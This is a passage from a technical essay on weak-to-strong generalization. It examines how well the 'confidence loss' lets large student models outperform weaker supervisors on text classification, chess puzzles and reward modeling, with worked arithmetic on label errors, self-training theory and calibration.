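The confidence loss beats naive finetuning in four of the six cases, by 1.4 to 4.3 points of accuracy, and matches it in one. In the sixth, BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, it lowers accuracy by 3.7 points and leaves the student less accurate than its supervisor. The gains are considerably smaller than those of Burns and colleagues, and they do not grow with the gap between supervisor and student. Averaged over the three datasets, the loss raises PGR from 0.24 to 0.26 under GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.38 under the stronger supervisor, but with so few datasets, one failure strongly affects the average. The results also have no error bars, and on a test set of about 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 89% has a standard error of about one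 point.

The results mostly fit the expectation that the loss helps more when the student is right in a larger share of its disagreements with its supervisor. The loss gains most on SciQ under GPT-2, where the naive student is 13 points ahead of its supervisor, and fails on BoolQ under GPT-2, where the student is only one point ahead. If that student and its supervisor disagreed on 15% of the BoolQ questions, the student would be right in just 53% of those disagreements, so the loss would reinforce almost as many errors as correct answers. The loss did help on BoolQ under Qwen-1.8B, though, where the naive student was only two points ahead.

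All the losses that give weight to the student's own answers failed in that hardest case. The product loss ended at a PGR of −0.16 and the adaptive loss that Guo and colleagues developed for image models at −0.08. Reverse KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which only change how the student's distance from the weak label is measured, stayed slightly above zero, as did naive finetuning. The confidence loss therefore carries a risk that naive finetuning does not, and a developer without true labels cannot directly see that the student has fallen below its supervisor.

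The method that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposes beats the confidence loss in all six cases, by between 0.04 and 0.26 in PGR. Unlike the confidence loss, though, it uses true labels from ARC, another set of science questions, to train a classifier to recognize which questions the student can answer. In one control experiment, the student has a second output trained on those ARC labels and is otherwise trained only on the weak labels. Under Qwen-1.8B, this reaches a PGR of 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA, which equals or exceeds the confidence loss on every dataset. A modest number of true labels from a related task may therefore help as much as the confidence loss, at least at this size.

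*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests larger students in a harder setting, where the supervisors learned from a different kind of data than the student sees. For example, the supervisors train on questions from Indian medical exams and then label questions from American ones. The students have 7 to 70 billion parameters, but only a linear classifier on top of each frozen pretrained model is trained. The confidence loss is one of several baselines. The proposed method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, improves on the best competing method for text by 57%. That result is better evidence about the value of having several supervisors than about the confidence loss, which was designed for one.

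Two studies that also cover preference data report practical difficulties with the loss. Xu and colleagues note that the warm-up needs careful tuning, and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* uses an α of only 0.2 because the loss can be unstable in small batches.

### The original gap remains untested in public

The compute rule EleutherAI used lets us compare the gaps in these studies. The table's last column gives the difference in pretraining compute in orders of magnitude, so 2 means a factor of 100.

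| Study | Supervisor | Student | Ratio of parameters | Gap in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | smallest model in the series | GPT-4 | not public | 7 |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama 3 8B | 16 | 2.4 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | 8 | 1.8 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-2 | Qwen-14B | 113 | 4.1 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Meditron-70B | 140 | 4.3 |

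The rule is rough, since developers often train small models on far more text than it assumes. Still, the widest public gaps in compute appear to be roughly 1,000 times smaller than the original. Nobody seems to have publicly repeated the test at the original gap, and outsiders cannot repeat it exactly because OpenAI has not released the models.

An approximate test would be expensive but feasible. By the same rule, a student supervised by GPT-2 would need about 400 billion parameters to reach seven orders of magnitude, which is about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model Meta released in 2024. The largest model listed in OpenAI's released code, with 72 billion parameters, would reach about 5.5 orders. The test would also have to compare maximum weights of 0.75 and 0.5, because EleutherAI and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used no maximum above 0.5.

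## Which label errors the loss removes

The confidence loss can raise accuracy only by changing answers. Its value therefore depends on how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student stops copying, and how many correct labels it abandons at the same time. Once the mixing weight α reaches 0.5, the student in effect trains on its own answers (as long as the threshold t is 0.5), so the formula from the previous section also gives the change in the accuracy of the training labels:

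change in label accuracy = d · (2r − 1)

Here d is the share of training examples on which the student disagrees with the label, and r is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. If d = 20% and r = 75%, replacing those labels with the student's answers corrects 15 labels in every 100 and makes 5 wrong, so label accuracy rises by 10 points. If r = 50%, the number of errors stays the same, and if r is lower, it rises.

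The value of r can be an average over very different groups of examples. Suppose again that the supervisor mislabels only sarcastic film reviews. When the student disagrees with a label, it corrects an error if the review is sarcastic and makes a new one if the review is plain. If 30 reviews in 100 are sarcastic, and the student disagrees with the labels on half of those and a tenth of the plain ones, it corrects 15 errors and makes 7 new ones. That is a gain of 8 points, with d = 22% and r = 68%.

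A developer without true labels can measure d but not r. Even so, the student's accuracy cannot differ from the supervisor's by more than d. For example, if a student agrees with its supervisor on 95% of the questions, its accuracy is within five percentage points of the supervisor's.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and supervisor agreed on test questions. Neither model had trained on these questions, so agreement on them reflects whether the student has learned to make the supervisor's kind of errors, rather than whether it has memorized particular labels. With naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes, because otherwise the two could agree only on questions the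 supervisor got right. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, the student repeats at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

The confidence loss significantly lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor had answered wrongly. Random disagreement would not produce this pattern. If a student reversed a random tenth of the answers from a supervisor with 70% accuracy, only 30% of the reversals would be correct, and the student would be less accurate than the supervisor.

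In a handful of settings, the ones where the loss worked best, agreement even fell below the student's accuracy on true labels. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy and c the share of its mistakes that the student copies. In a two-class task, the questions on which the student agrees with a correct supervisor count towards both the student's accuracy and the agreement, so they cancel in the difference:

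student accuracy − agreement = (1 − a) · (1 − c) − (1 − a) · c = (1 − a) · (1 − 2c)

The difference is positive exactly when c is below one half, so in those settings the student repeated fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes, even though it had trained on labels containing mistakes of the same kind.

Even without the loss, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often. They had expected the opposite, since larger models have more capacity to copy the supervisor. They saw the same trend when they measured cross-entropy instead of counting answers. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited, and point to similar observations in research on knowledge distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs.

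This helps explain why the loss benefits large students. By the time α reaches 0.5, a large student already disagrees with many of the supervisor's mistakes, and the loss preserves those disagreements. A small student has copied more of the mistakes by then, so it has fewer disagreements to preserve. Small students did slightly worse with the loss than without it, as expected from this explanation, although the smaller maximum weight used for them may have contributed.

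### Mistakes that arrive late

Part of the copying happens after the student has learned the task, so stopping training at the right moment would avoid that part. In naive finetuning on the text tasks, across all pairs of models, stopping each student at its best point raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to held-out weak labels. Finding the best point requires true labels. When the gap between the weak and strong models is large, the confidence loss cuts the advantage of best-point stopping over weak-label stopping from about 15 points to about 5.

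The smaller advantage suggests that a student trained with the loss stays closer to its peak, because the labels can no longer easily pull it away. There is a complication, though. At the widest gap, a student trained with the loss has only about 20 points of PGR left to gain, compared with about 75 for naive finetuning. Five points out of 20 is a quarter of the remaining gap and 15 out of 75 is a fifth, so in relative terms a perfect stopping rule might help both students about equally. (The comparison is rough, because the early-stopping figures describe large gaps in general.)

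Noise works in the other direction. The best point on a jagged accuracy curve is partly a lucky measurement, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, so even a student that never overfitted would appear to gain a little from perfect stopping. Some of the 5 points may come from this noise. The curves over training are better evidence than either number, and they show that the confidence loss reduced the copying.

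### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

To see how much the type of error matters, the team made several sets of labels for each dataset, each as accurate as a real weak supervisor's labels. They created each set by flipping some of the true labels according to a rule. The table lists each rule with an interpretation of what a student would have to learn to reproduce the errors.

| Labels that are wrong | What copying them requires |
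|---|---|
| Those a weak model gets wrong | knowing the limits of a small model |
| A random selection | memorizing individual examples |
| Those with the longest prompts | noticing the length of the prompt |
| Those with the shortest prompts | noticing the length of the prompt |
| Those on which the strong ceiling is least confident | knowing which questions a large model finds hard |
| Those the strong ceiling gets right most confidently | knowing which questions a large model finds easy |

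PGR differed greatly between these label sets, although they were equally accurate. How well each method worked also depended on the type of error, so the confidence loss may not give the same gain with another kind of supervisor as it did with real weak labels.

In the paper's training curves for three datasets, a student trained on a weak model's labels often generalizes well at first and then starts to learn the weak model's errors. The confidence loss reduces how much it learns them. When the wrong labels are on the longest prompts, the student starts to learn the errors much sooner. When the errors are random, generalization often improves throughout training.

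The loss protects the student's answers only once α has warmed up to about 0.5, after 13% to 20% of training. If the student has learned by then to give the opposite answer to long questions, its hardened predictions contain the same errors as the labels, and the loss reinforces them. Naive finetuning already averages out random errors, so the loss has less to correct there. The loss should therefore help most with errors of intermediate difficulty, which a student learns eventually but not at once. The mistakes of a much smaller language model seem to be of this sort.

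The expected results for the last two rows of the table are less clear. If the labels are wrong exactly where the ceiling is unsure, the student has little knowledge to contradict them. If they are wrong on the easiest questions, the student may know the right answers, but the clearest examples of the task are all mislabeled, which could mislead it about what the task is. Burns and colleagues warn against choosing a convenient error type for experiments. Random noise, for instance, makes generalization easy, but the errors that matter in the end are those of human supervisors.

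### Writing the weak label into the question

Human errors may be easy for a future model to predict, so the team also tested an extreme case in which copying the supervisor takes no skill. They added the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. A student could then match the supervisor perfectly by repeating that word.

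Average PGR across the tasks was 0.002 ± 0.003 with naive finetuning and 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss, down from around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The average for the loss is smaller than its margin of uncertainty, so it does not establish a gain. The loss did produce a real improvement on several tasks, but almost none on most.

The formula for label accuracy explains the failure. When a student repeats the supervisor's answer, d is close to zero, so d · (2r − 1) is close to zero whatever r is. The student's hardened prediction equals the rounded weak label, and the extra term only makes the student more certain of the copied answer. The loss cannot create disagreement, apart from the few answers that the median threshold flips. It can preserve or amplify disagreement that exists when α becomes large, but here the student had presumably learned to copy the supervisor before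 then. Where the loss did help, some students may not yet have learned to copy the supervisor when α became large, but the published averages are not enough to tell whether this is the reason.

The result limits what the text benchmarks can show about human supervision. If a future model predicts human judgments as easily as these students read the verdict in the prompt, an 80% recovery on the original tasks is weak evidence of how the loss would perform with human labels. Real human errors would probably be harder to predict than a word in the prompt, but easier than a small model's errors are for GPT-4.

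### How self-training can clean up labels

The two theoretical papers on self-training that Burns and colleagues cite both analyze procedures that differ from the confidence loss.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a student that must fit another model's labels and also give the same answer to an input and to slightly altered versions of it. The second requirement is called input consistency. Two examples are neighbors if small changes can turn both into the same input, as when two photographs differ by a slight shift.

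The central assumption is expansion: within each class, the neighbors of any small enough group of examples make up a share of the class at least c times as large as the group's own share. The theorem needs an expansion factor above 3, and the labels must be wrong on less than a third of each class. In the formula below, c is the expansion factor or 1 divided by the error rate in the worst class, whichever is smaller, and μ bounds the share of examples so close to another class that a small alteration can change the true answer:

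student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (error of the labels) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

The proof limits the size of the group of examples on which both the student and the labels are wrong. Because the student answers consistently, it must give the same wrong answer to these examples' neighbors. By expansion, there are many such neighbors, and most have correct labels, which the student now contradicts. Once the group exceeds 1/(c − 1) times the label error, contradicting the neighbors' labels adds more loss than agreeing with the wrong labels removes, so the best student does not keep a group that large. The same limit applies to new mistakes outside the group, which accounts for the 2 in the formula.

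Suppose the classes do not touch, so that μ is 0. If the labels are wrong on 10% of each class and the expansion factor is 6, the bound on the student's error is 4%. If they are wrong on 30% of each class, c is at most 3.33 and the bound is 25.7%, only slightly below the labels' own error rate. The theorem does not cover a supervisor with 65% accuracy on balanced data, like the GPT-2 models in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

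Systematic errors also make the expansion assumption less plausible. If sarcastic reviews make up 30% of the positive class and all have the wrong label, their neighbors must cover more than 90% of that class. This seems unlikely when sarcastic reviews mostly resemble one another. Wei and colleagues support the assumption with images from a generative model, but their paper includes no comparable evidence for text questions.

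The confidence loss has no consistency term. The theorem's student fits fixed labels from an earlier model, so it resembles naive finetuning with an added consistency requirement. Burns and colleagues tried such a requirement, using rephrased questions, without success. The theorem's mechanism may still operate in a weaker form, because a network's shared parameters already tend to make it answer similar inputs alike.

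A companion theorem needs no labels. Under expansion, a student that is merely consistent recovers the true classes, though not their names, provided that it assigns enough examples to every class. This condition prevents collapse into one class, as the median threshold does in the confidence loss. The theorem also suggests why a few noisy labels may be enough when the classes are well separated, since the labels are needed only to name the classes.

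### When self-training removes a bias and when it adds one

The other paper, *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020), studies a linear classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading clue. The classifier's input consists of a signal, which determines the true class, and a spurious feature, which correlates with the class in the original training data but is unrelated to it in new data. In film reviews, the signal could be the wording and the spurious feature the number of exclamation marks. Self-training starts from the classifier trained on the original data and minimizes the uncertainty of its predictions on new, unlabeled examples.

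They prove that this drives the weight on the spurious feature to zero if the signal separates the classes well and the initial classifier is reasonably accurate and does not rely too heavily on the spurious feature.

Their training loss is exp(−|s|), where s is the classifier's score, positive for one class and negative for the other. This loss can remove the unwanted feature or strengthen it, depending on how confident the classifier is without it. Suppose the feature adds 0.5 to the score of half the examples and subtracts 0.5 from the other half. For examples that score 2 from the signal alone, the average loss is 0.153 with the feature and 0.135 without it, so training reduces the feature's weight. For examples that score 0, the average loss is 0.61 with the feature and 1 without it, so training increases the weight.

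Chen and colleagues use undecided examples to construct two failures. In the first, the classifier does not use the signal, and self-training makes it rely increasingly on the misleading feature. In the second, the classifier already gets most examples right with high confidence. The loss on those examples is practically zero, so a small undecided group determines the outcome and again pushes the classifier toward the misleading feature. The classifier therefore needs many examples that fall between undecided and confidently classified.

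This theorem is closer to the confidence loss than the expansion theorem is. Chen and colleagues show that, with their loss, minimizing uncertainty is the same as training on the classifier's own rounded answers, updated after every step. With t = 0.5, the self-target term of the confidence loss equals ln(1 + exp(−|z|)), where z is the student's logit, and for confident predictions this is nearly identical to their exp(−|z|). But the theorem contains no weak labels, so it describes only what the self-target term would do alone, in a linear model that starts from a decent classifier. If a weak supervisor counts exclamation marks, its labels keep at least a quarter of the weight in the target, and they train the student to count them too.

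Evidence from a related setting suggests that the second failure is realistic. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines students whose supervisors learned from data with such misleading clues. In one of its settings, the examples on which the student was confident came almost exclusively from the majority group, where the clue points to the right class. Both the supervisor and the student nearly always classified these examples correctly, so the loss has almost no errors to remove there. Its effect would have to come from the minority group, where the student is unsure and hardening acts most strongly.

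### Disagreement and gain

Another line of theory connects a student's improvement to its distance from the supervisor, which looks like a direct justification for encouraging disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks in which a model predicts a number and training minimizes the average squared error. They call the student's remaining error on the weak labels the misfit. Their theorem is

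student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

If the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the trained student differs from the supervisor's labels by a squared error of 2, the student's true squared error is at most 3.

The result requires two things. The functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available, and the truth must be one of them. Training then selects the function in this set that is closest to the weak labels. To see why the theorem holds, write the supervisor's error as a sum of squares:

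(truth − label)² = (truth − student)² + (student − label)² + 2 · (truth − student) · (student − label)

Averaged over the data, the three terms are the student's true error, the misfit, and a cross term. The cross term cannot be negative. If it were, moving the student a small step towards the truth would bring it closer to the labels, but the student is already as close to them as the set allows. So the supervisor's error is at least the student's true error plus the misfit.

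In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. A second theorem allows for limited data and a true function that the student can only closely approximate, but it adds error terms. Training only the last, linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition, but finetuning the whole network does not. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the argument to classification with cross-entropy, where the misfit becomes a KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ.

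None of this shows that increasing disagreement improves accuracy. The theorem concerns the misfit that remains after the student is fitted to the labels as closely as possible, and Charikar and colleagues point out that their objective has no added term. That misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express. The confidence loss deliberately keeps the student from the best fit, so the argument about the cross term fails, and a large distance from the labels may consist of the student's own mistakes, as when a student disagrees often because it answers at random.

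Disagreement even bounds the gain from the other side, since accuracy in a two-class task cannot rise by more than d. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar bound for classification with KL divergence as the error:

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C · √D

where D is the divergence between the student's and the supervisor's predictions and C is a constant. They describe this as a paradox of naive finetuning: the student can only become much better than its supervisor if D is large, and training makes D small. The confidence loss relaxes the constraint by no longer rewarding the student for pure imitation. But the bound has two sides, and a larger D gives the student more room to do worse as well.

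### Confidence and calibration

On the text tasks, the loss must do more than make the student surer of the answers it would have given anyway. Multiplying all the student's logits by 3, for example, would raise its confidence without moving any prediction across 0.5, so its agreement with the supervisor would stay the same. Burns and colleagues found that agreement fell, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. The median threshold also encourages the student to move its cutoff between the classes, which does change answers, so some of the corrected mistakes may come from a better cutoff rather than a better understanding of the individual questions.

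The loss may still make the student more confident than its accuracy warrants. For example, a calibrated supervisor might have 70% accuracy and give only labels of 0.7 or 0.3. A student that disagrees with it on 20% of the questions, and is right on 75% of those, has 80% accuracy. If the student's predictions exactly match its blended targets, then at α = 0.5 its confidence is 0.85 where the two agree and 0.65 where they disagree. The average is 0.81, close to its accuracy. At α = 0.75, its confidence is 0.925 and 0.825, or about 0.91 on average. This higher weight, which Burns and colleagues used for the largest students, would make this student overconfident by about 10 points, but it would not make a student with accuracy above 90% overconfident.

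Yao and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the calibration errors of a student and its supervisor differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)). In the example with α = 0.75, D is about 0.31 and the bound is 0.52, which rules out very little. The theorem constrains students that stay close to their supervisors, but the confidence loss works by letting them move away.

The experiments used naive training with small GPT-2 and Pythia models on a dataset of harmless and harmful replies. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the students trained for more epochs and imitated their supervisors more closely, their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisor's level. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its much smaller supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which had an accuracy of 90.95%.

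Copying a supervisor can improve calibration while harming accuracy. The confidence loss counteracts copying, so it probably raises accuracy but worsens calibration. Worse calibration matters to anyone who uses the student's probabilities, for instance to decide which cases need a human check. The main experiments report accuracy and PGR, neither of which measures calibration.

### The student's own mistakes

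A student that trains on its own answers also trains on its own errors. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested a simple version of such self-training in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and eight datasets covering mathematics, planning, logic and other skills. They trained each student on a weaker model's answers, had that student answer the same questions, and trained a second student on the new answers.

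The students corrected more of the weak model's mistakes than they added of their own, so their labels were more accurate than the weak labels. Yet the second student, trained on these new labels, did worse than the first. Training on a mixture of weak and new labels gave better results than using the new labels alone, but no better than using the weak labels alone.

This is a problem for the arithmetic at the start of the section, which implies that more accurate labels should help. Zhou and colleagues blame the student's overconfidence and the limited diversity of its answers. The experiments on error types suggest another explanation, which is compatible with theirs. A weak model's labels contain more mistakes, but many of them are hard for a larger student to learn. The student's own labels contain fewer mistakes, but they are all ones that a model of its kind makes naturally, so a new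 student of the same kind will reproduce nearly all of them. The new student can therefore learn more mistakes from more accurate labels. Consistent with this, *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* found that relabeling helped with random noise, which a model's own answers filter out.

The mixture is the closest of these tests to the confidence loss. If it contains every question twice, once with the supervisor's label and once with the student's, training on it amounts to training on the blended target with α = 0.5. But the mixture's student labels come from a finished model that has already absorbed some of the supervisor's errors, whereas the confidence loss uses the current student's answers, starting early in training. If the student copies errors late in training, its early answers are the better ones to preserve.

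The gaps in size were also small. In the main comparisons, a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 1.8 billion, 1.8 billion supervised 4 billion, and 4 billion supervised 7 billion. Assuming compute grows with the square of the parameter count, the students used roughly 13, 5 and 3 times as much compute as their supervisors. Burns and colleagues also found that the confidence loss helped little or did harm in this range. The experiment is good evidence that a student's own answers are poor training material at such gaps, but it doesn't show what would happen with a student thousands of times larger than its supervisor.

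## Chess puzzles and reward models

The evidence so far comes from text questions with two possible answers. Burns and colleagues also ran the weak-to-strong experiment on chess puzzles and ChatGPT's reward modeling data, but published no accuracy or PGR for the confidence loss on either task.

### What is on record

Burns and colleagues write that none of their methods works consistently in all settings. A summary plot shows the best method for each kind of task: the confidence loss for text, a chain of intermediate models for chess, and an extra round of unsupervised training for reward models. The confidence loss was therefore probably not the best method for chess or reward models. It may have done harm there, helped a little less than the best method, or never been tested.

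The other plots don't show how the loss affects chess or reward models. In the 2024 conference version, Burns and colleagues plot student-supervisor agreement with and without the loss on the text tasks, but only without it on reward models. Their chess plots compare naive finetuning, the chain of intermediate models, and the pretrained model with no finetuning.

The only direct statement about the loss on chess comes from EleutherAI, which lists among OpenAI's findings that the loss is effective "for NLP tasks (and large models) but not chess (or smaller models)". EleutherAI trained models only on text classification, so this is its interpretation of OpenAI's results, not a separate test. For reward models, EleutherAI reports only that naive weak-to-strong training did poorly and does not discuss the loss.

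| Task | Published scores for the loss | Does the formula fit the task? | Best method in the OpenAI experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 22 datasets | yes | confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | none; EleutherAI lists it as ineffective | only without the half-and-half threshold | chain of intermediate models |
| Reward models | none | yes, if the order of the replies is random | generative finetuning |

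### Chess students that play worse after training

In the chess task, the prompt lists a game's moves so far in standard notation (it might begin "1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3"), and the model writes the next move. The answer to one easy puzzle is Qxc1+, a queen capture that gives check. Many puzzles take several moves to solve, but the test scores only the first.

The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with true solutions, then labeled another 50,000. The students trained on those labels for five epochs, with a batch size of 32 and no early stopping. The test set had 5,000 other puzzles.

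The student models came from the GPT-4 series, whose pretraining data included chess games in the same notation, all between players with an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of at least 1800. A pretrained model can therefore continue a game zero-shot, meaning without finetuning. However, it has learned to predict the move a good player made, which may not be the best move in a puzzle position.

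Naive finetuning gave a PGR close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but PGR could exceed 0.4 when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on text.

PGR can fall as students get larger even if the larger students play no worse. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and students of every size solve 30%. If the ceiling rises with student size from 40% to 60% to 80%, PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.17. Burns and colleagues describe the accuracy curves for the smallest supervisors as flat, which would be enough to produce the trend, though they also see hints that the largest students do slightly worse.

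After naive finetuning, some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did zero-shot. PGR does not show this drop because it compares the student with its supervisor. For example, if a model solves 40% of the puzzles zero-shot, and finetuning on labels from a supervisor with 5% accuracy lowers this to 10%, its PGR against a ceiling of 80% is still positive, at 0.07.

In the text tasks, the model has to answer 0 or 1 and needs the weak labels to learn what the digits mean. A chess prompt already looks like the games in the pretraining data, so the model can produce a move without them. The labels can still shift it from typical moves to the best ones, but a poor supervisor gives the student mostly wrong moves. Any useful supervisor is right more than half of the time on a balanced two-class task, whereas a chess supervisor may be wrong on most puzzles and still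 be far better than random choice among some 30 legal moves.

Wrong labels are only part of the problem. Burns and colleagues also finetuned models on true solutions to easy puzzles only, those with difficulty ratings up to a cutoff between 800 and 1300. These models beat their zero-shot performance on the average test puzzle, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The ratings come from human players and apply to the whole solution, so they are an imperfect guide to what a model finds hard. A weak supervisor's correct labels presumably fall mostly on easy puzzles. If so, even a method that discarded every wrong label would leave the student with roughly its zero-shot ability on hard puzzles.

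### The loss when the answer is a move

The half-and-half threshold doesn't apply to chess, because there are thousands of possible moves, each with its own text, and nobody knows in advance how often each should be the right answer in a batch of 32.

The rest of the loss carries over. Hard bootstrapping as Reed and colleagues defined it needs no threshold, because the model's own answer is simply the class with the highest probability. For chess that gives

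L = −(1 − α) · ln p(supervisor's move) − α · ln p(student's move)

where p is the student's probability for a whole move. Collapse is also a smaller danger than in the text tasks. The second term is zero when the student is certain of its current move in every position, and such a student still plays different moves in different positions, about as well as it did before.

Applying this to generated text takes some care, because a language model writes a move in pieces and training usually evaluates each piece after the label's preceding pieces. Suppose the supervisor's move is Qxc1+ and the student's top choice is Rd8. If the training code hardens the student's prediction at every piece of the supervisor's text, then after the "Q" it reinforces the student's most likely queen move instead of Rd8. To reinforce Rd8, the code has to let the student write its own move and train on that as a second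 text. At α = 0.5 this amounts to putting each puzzle into the training data twice, once with each model's move.

Doubling the data works for any kind of generated answer, but generating fresh student answers at every step takes little compute for a chess move and a lot for an essay. Answers generated once, before or between training runs, take less compute but don't reflect the student's later improvement. It is also unclear what counts as disagreement between long answers, since two differently worded texts can make the same claim. In the closest experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, a mixture of weak labels and a finished student's answers did no better than the weak labels alone.

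The larger obstacle is that two models can disagree about a move and both be wrong. In a two-class task this is impossible. With more classes, the change in label accuracy from putting the student's answers in place of the labels becomes

change in label accuracy = d · (r − w)

where d is the share of puzzles on which the models disagree, r is the share of those on which the student is right, and w is the share on which the supervisor is right. With two classes, w is 1 − r and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

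Suppose the student and the supervisor agree on 40 of 100 puzzles and are right on 20 of them. On the other 60, the student is right on 15, the supervisor on 10, and neither on 35. The student solves 35% of the puzzles and the supervisor 30%, so replacing the supervisor's labels with the student's moves raises label accuracy by five percentage points. But where the two disagree, the loss would reinforce the student's move over the label, and 45 of those 60 moves are wrong.

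Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.2 to the supervisor's move, 0.5 to its own top choice and 0.3 to the correct move, which neither model chose. The loss gradient with respect to each move's logit is the student's probability minus the target.

| Move | Student's probability | Gradient, naive finetuning | Gradient, α = 0.5 | Gradient, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's move | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
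| Student's favorite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Correct move | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Training lowers the correct move's probability at the same rate whatever α is, and the loss only determines which of the two wrong moves replaces it.

This may explain why PGR falls with student size in chess but rises on text, even though larger students agree with their supervisor less often in both. Disagreeing with the supervisor's mistakes helps less when the student often makes a different mistake instead.

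The product loss, which multiplies the two models' probabilities, could in principle find the correct move. If the supervisor gives the three moves 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the student gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.16. After rescaling, the third move, which is correct, gets 0.62, although neither model ranked it first. Burns and colleagues suggest that the product loss might suit generative tasks, but they report no such test. It would also need different labels, because their chess supervisor passes on only its most likely move. That move in effect has a probability of 1, so it remains the whole target after multiplication, and the product loss becomes naive finetuning.

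Single-move labels also change the effect of α. On text, when the weak label is uncertain, the student's answer can get the larger share of the target even if α is below 0.5. A chess label puts all its weight on one move, so a different move chosen by the student gets the larger share only when α exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.5, the maximum used on text for all but the largest students, the target is split evenly between the two moves and the outcome depends on similar positions.

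The warm-up might also suit chess badly. If the chess runs kept the text schedule, the warm-up took the first 20% of training. That is one full epoch of a five-epoch run, so a student would have seen every weak label once before α reached its maximum, compared with 40% of them on text. Chess also has less need of a warm-up, because the student's first answers are zero-shot moves, which can be better than the weak labels. Starting with a high α would test this, and it might at least keep students from falling below their zero-shot score.

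### Why a chain of intermediate models helped

The method that did work on chess is also called bootstrapping, but it has little in common with hard bootstrapping. Alignment researchers had long discussed aligning a model only slightly more capable than people, using it to align a somewhat better one, and so on. Burns and colleagues imitated this with four models of increasing size. Each model labels a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next larger one, so no model labels the puzzles it was trained on.

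The chain raised PGR, especially for the largest students. With naive finetuning, accuracy flattened as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but in the chain it kept rising with each larger model.

An invented example shows why small steps can work better than one large jump. Suppose the four models solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the puzzles when trained on true labels, and a small step recovers 40% of the gap while the single large jump recovers only 5%.

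| Model | Trained on true labels | Trained in the chain | Trained directly by the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 20% | |
| Second | 40% | 28% | |
| Third | 60% | 41% | |
| Largest | 80% | 56% | 23% |

The chain recovers about 60% of the whole gap. This example is optimistic, because the team measured the PGR above 0.4 for small gaps with supervisors trained on true labels. The third model in the chain solves 41% of the puzzles, while a properly trained supervisor of its size solves 60%, and it has inherited some of the smallest model's mistakes. If each step recovers only 20%, the largest model reaches 41%, which is a PGR of 0.35 and still far better than the direct jump.

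In preliminary experiments, the chain gave small improvements on text tasks and none on reward models. Burns and colleagues conjecture that this is because chess is the only setting where naive PGR falls as the gap grows. A simple calculation is consistent with this for text, where PGR grows with the student. Suppose a supervisor has 60% accuracy and three larger models have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. A direct jump to the largest model that recovers half of the gap reaches 75%, and three steps that each recover 30% also reach about 75%.

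The conjecture is less convincing for reward models. The student's accuracy is (1 − PGR) · supervisor + PGR · ceiling, so if PGR were the same at every gap, a better supervisor would always produce a better student and any chain would help. For example, with a supervisor at 62%, ceilings of 65%, 68% and 71%, and a PGR of 0.1 at every step, the direct jump gives 62.9% and the chain 63.7%. That would nearly double PGR, yet the team saw no improvement. Perhaps the inherited mistakes cancel the gain, or a difference of under one point was too small to notice. The conference version also raises the possibility that chains suffer from "model collapse", the deterioration of models trained on other models' output, but leaves this to future work.

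### Reward models fit the formula

A reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies. The task therefore has two classes, "first reply better" and "second reply better", and the supervisor provides a soft label, so all of the algebra for text classification applies.

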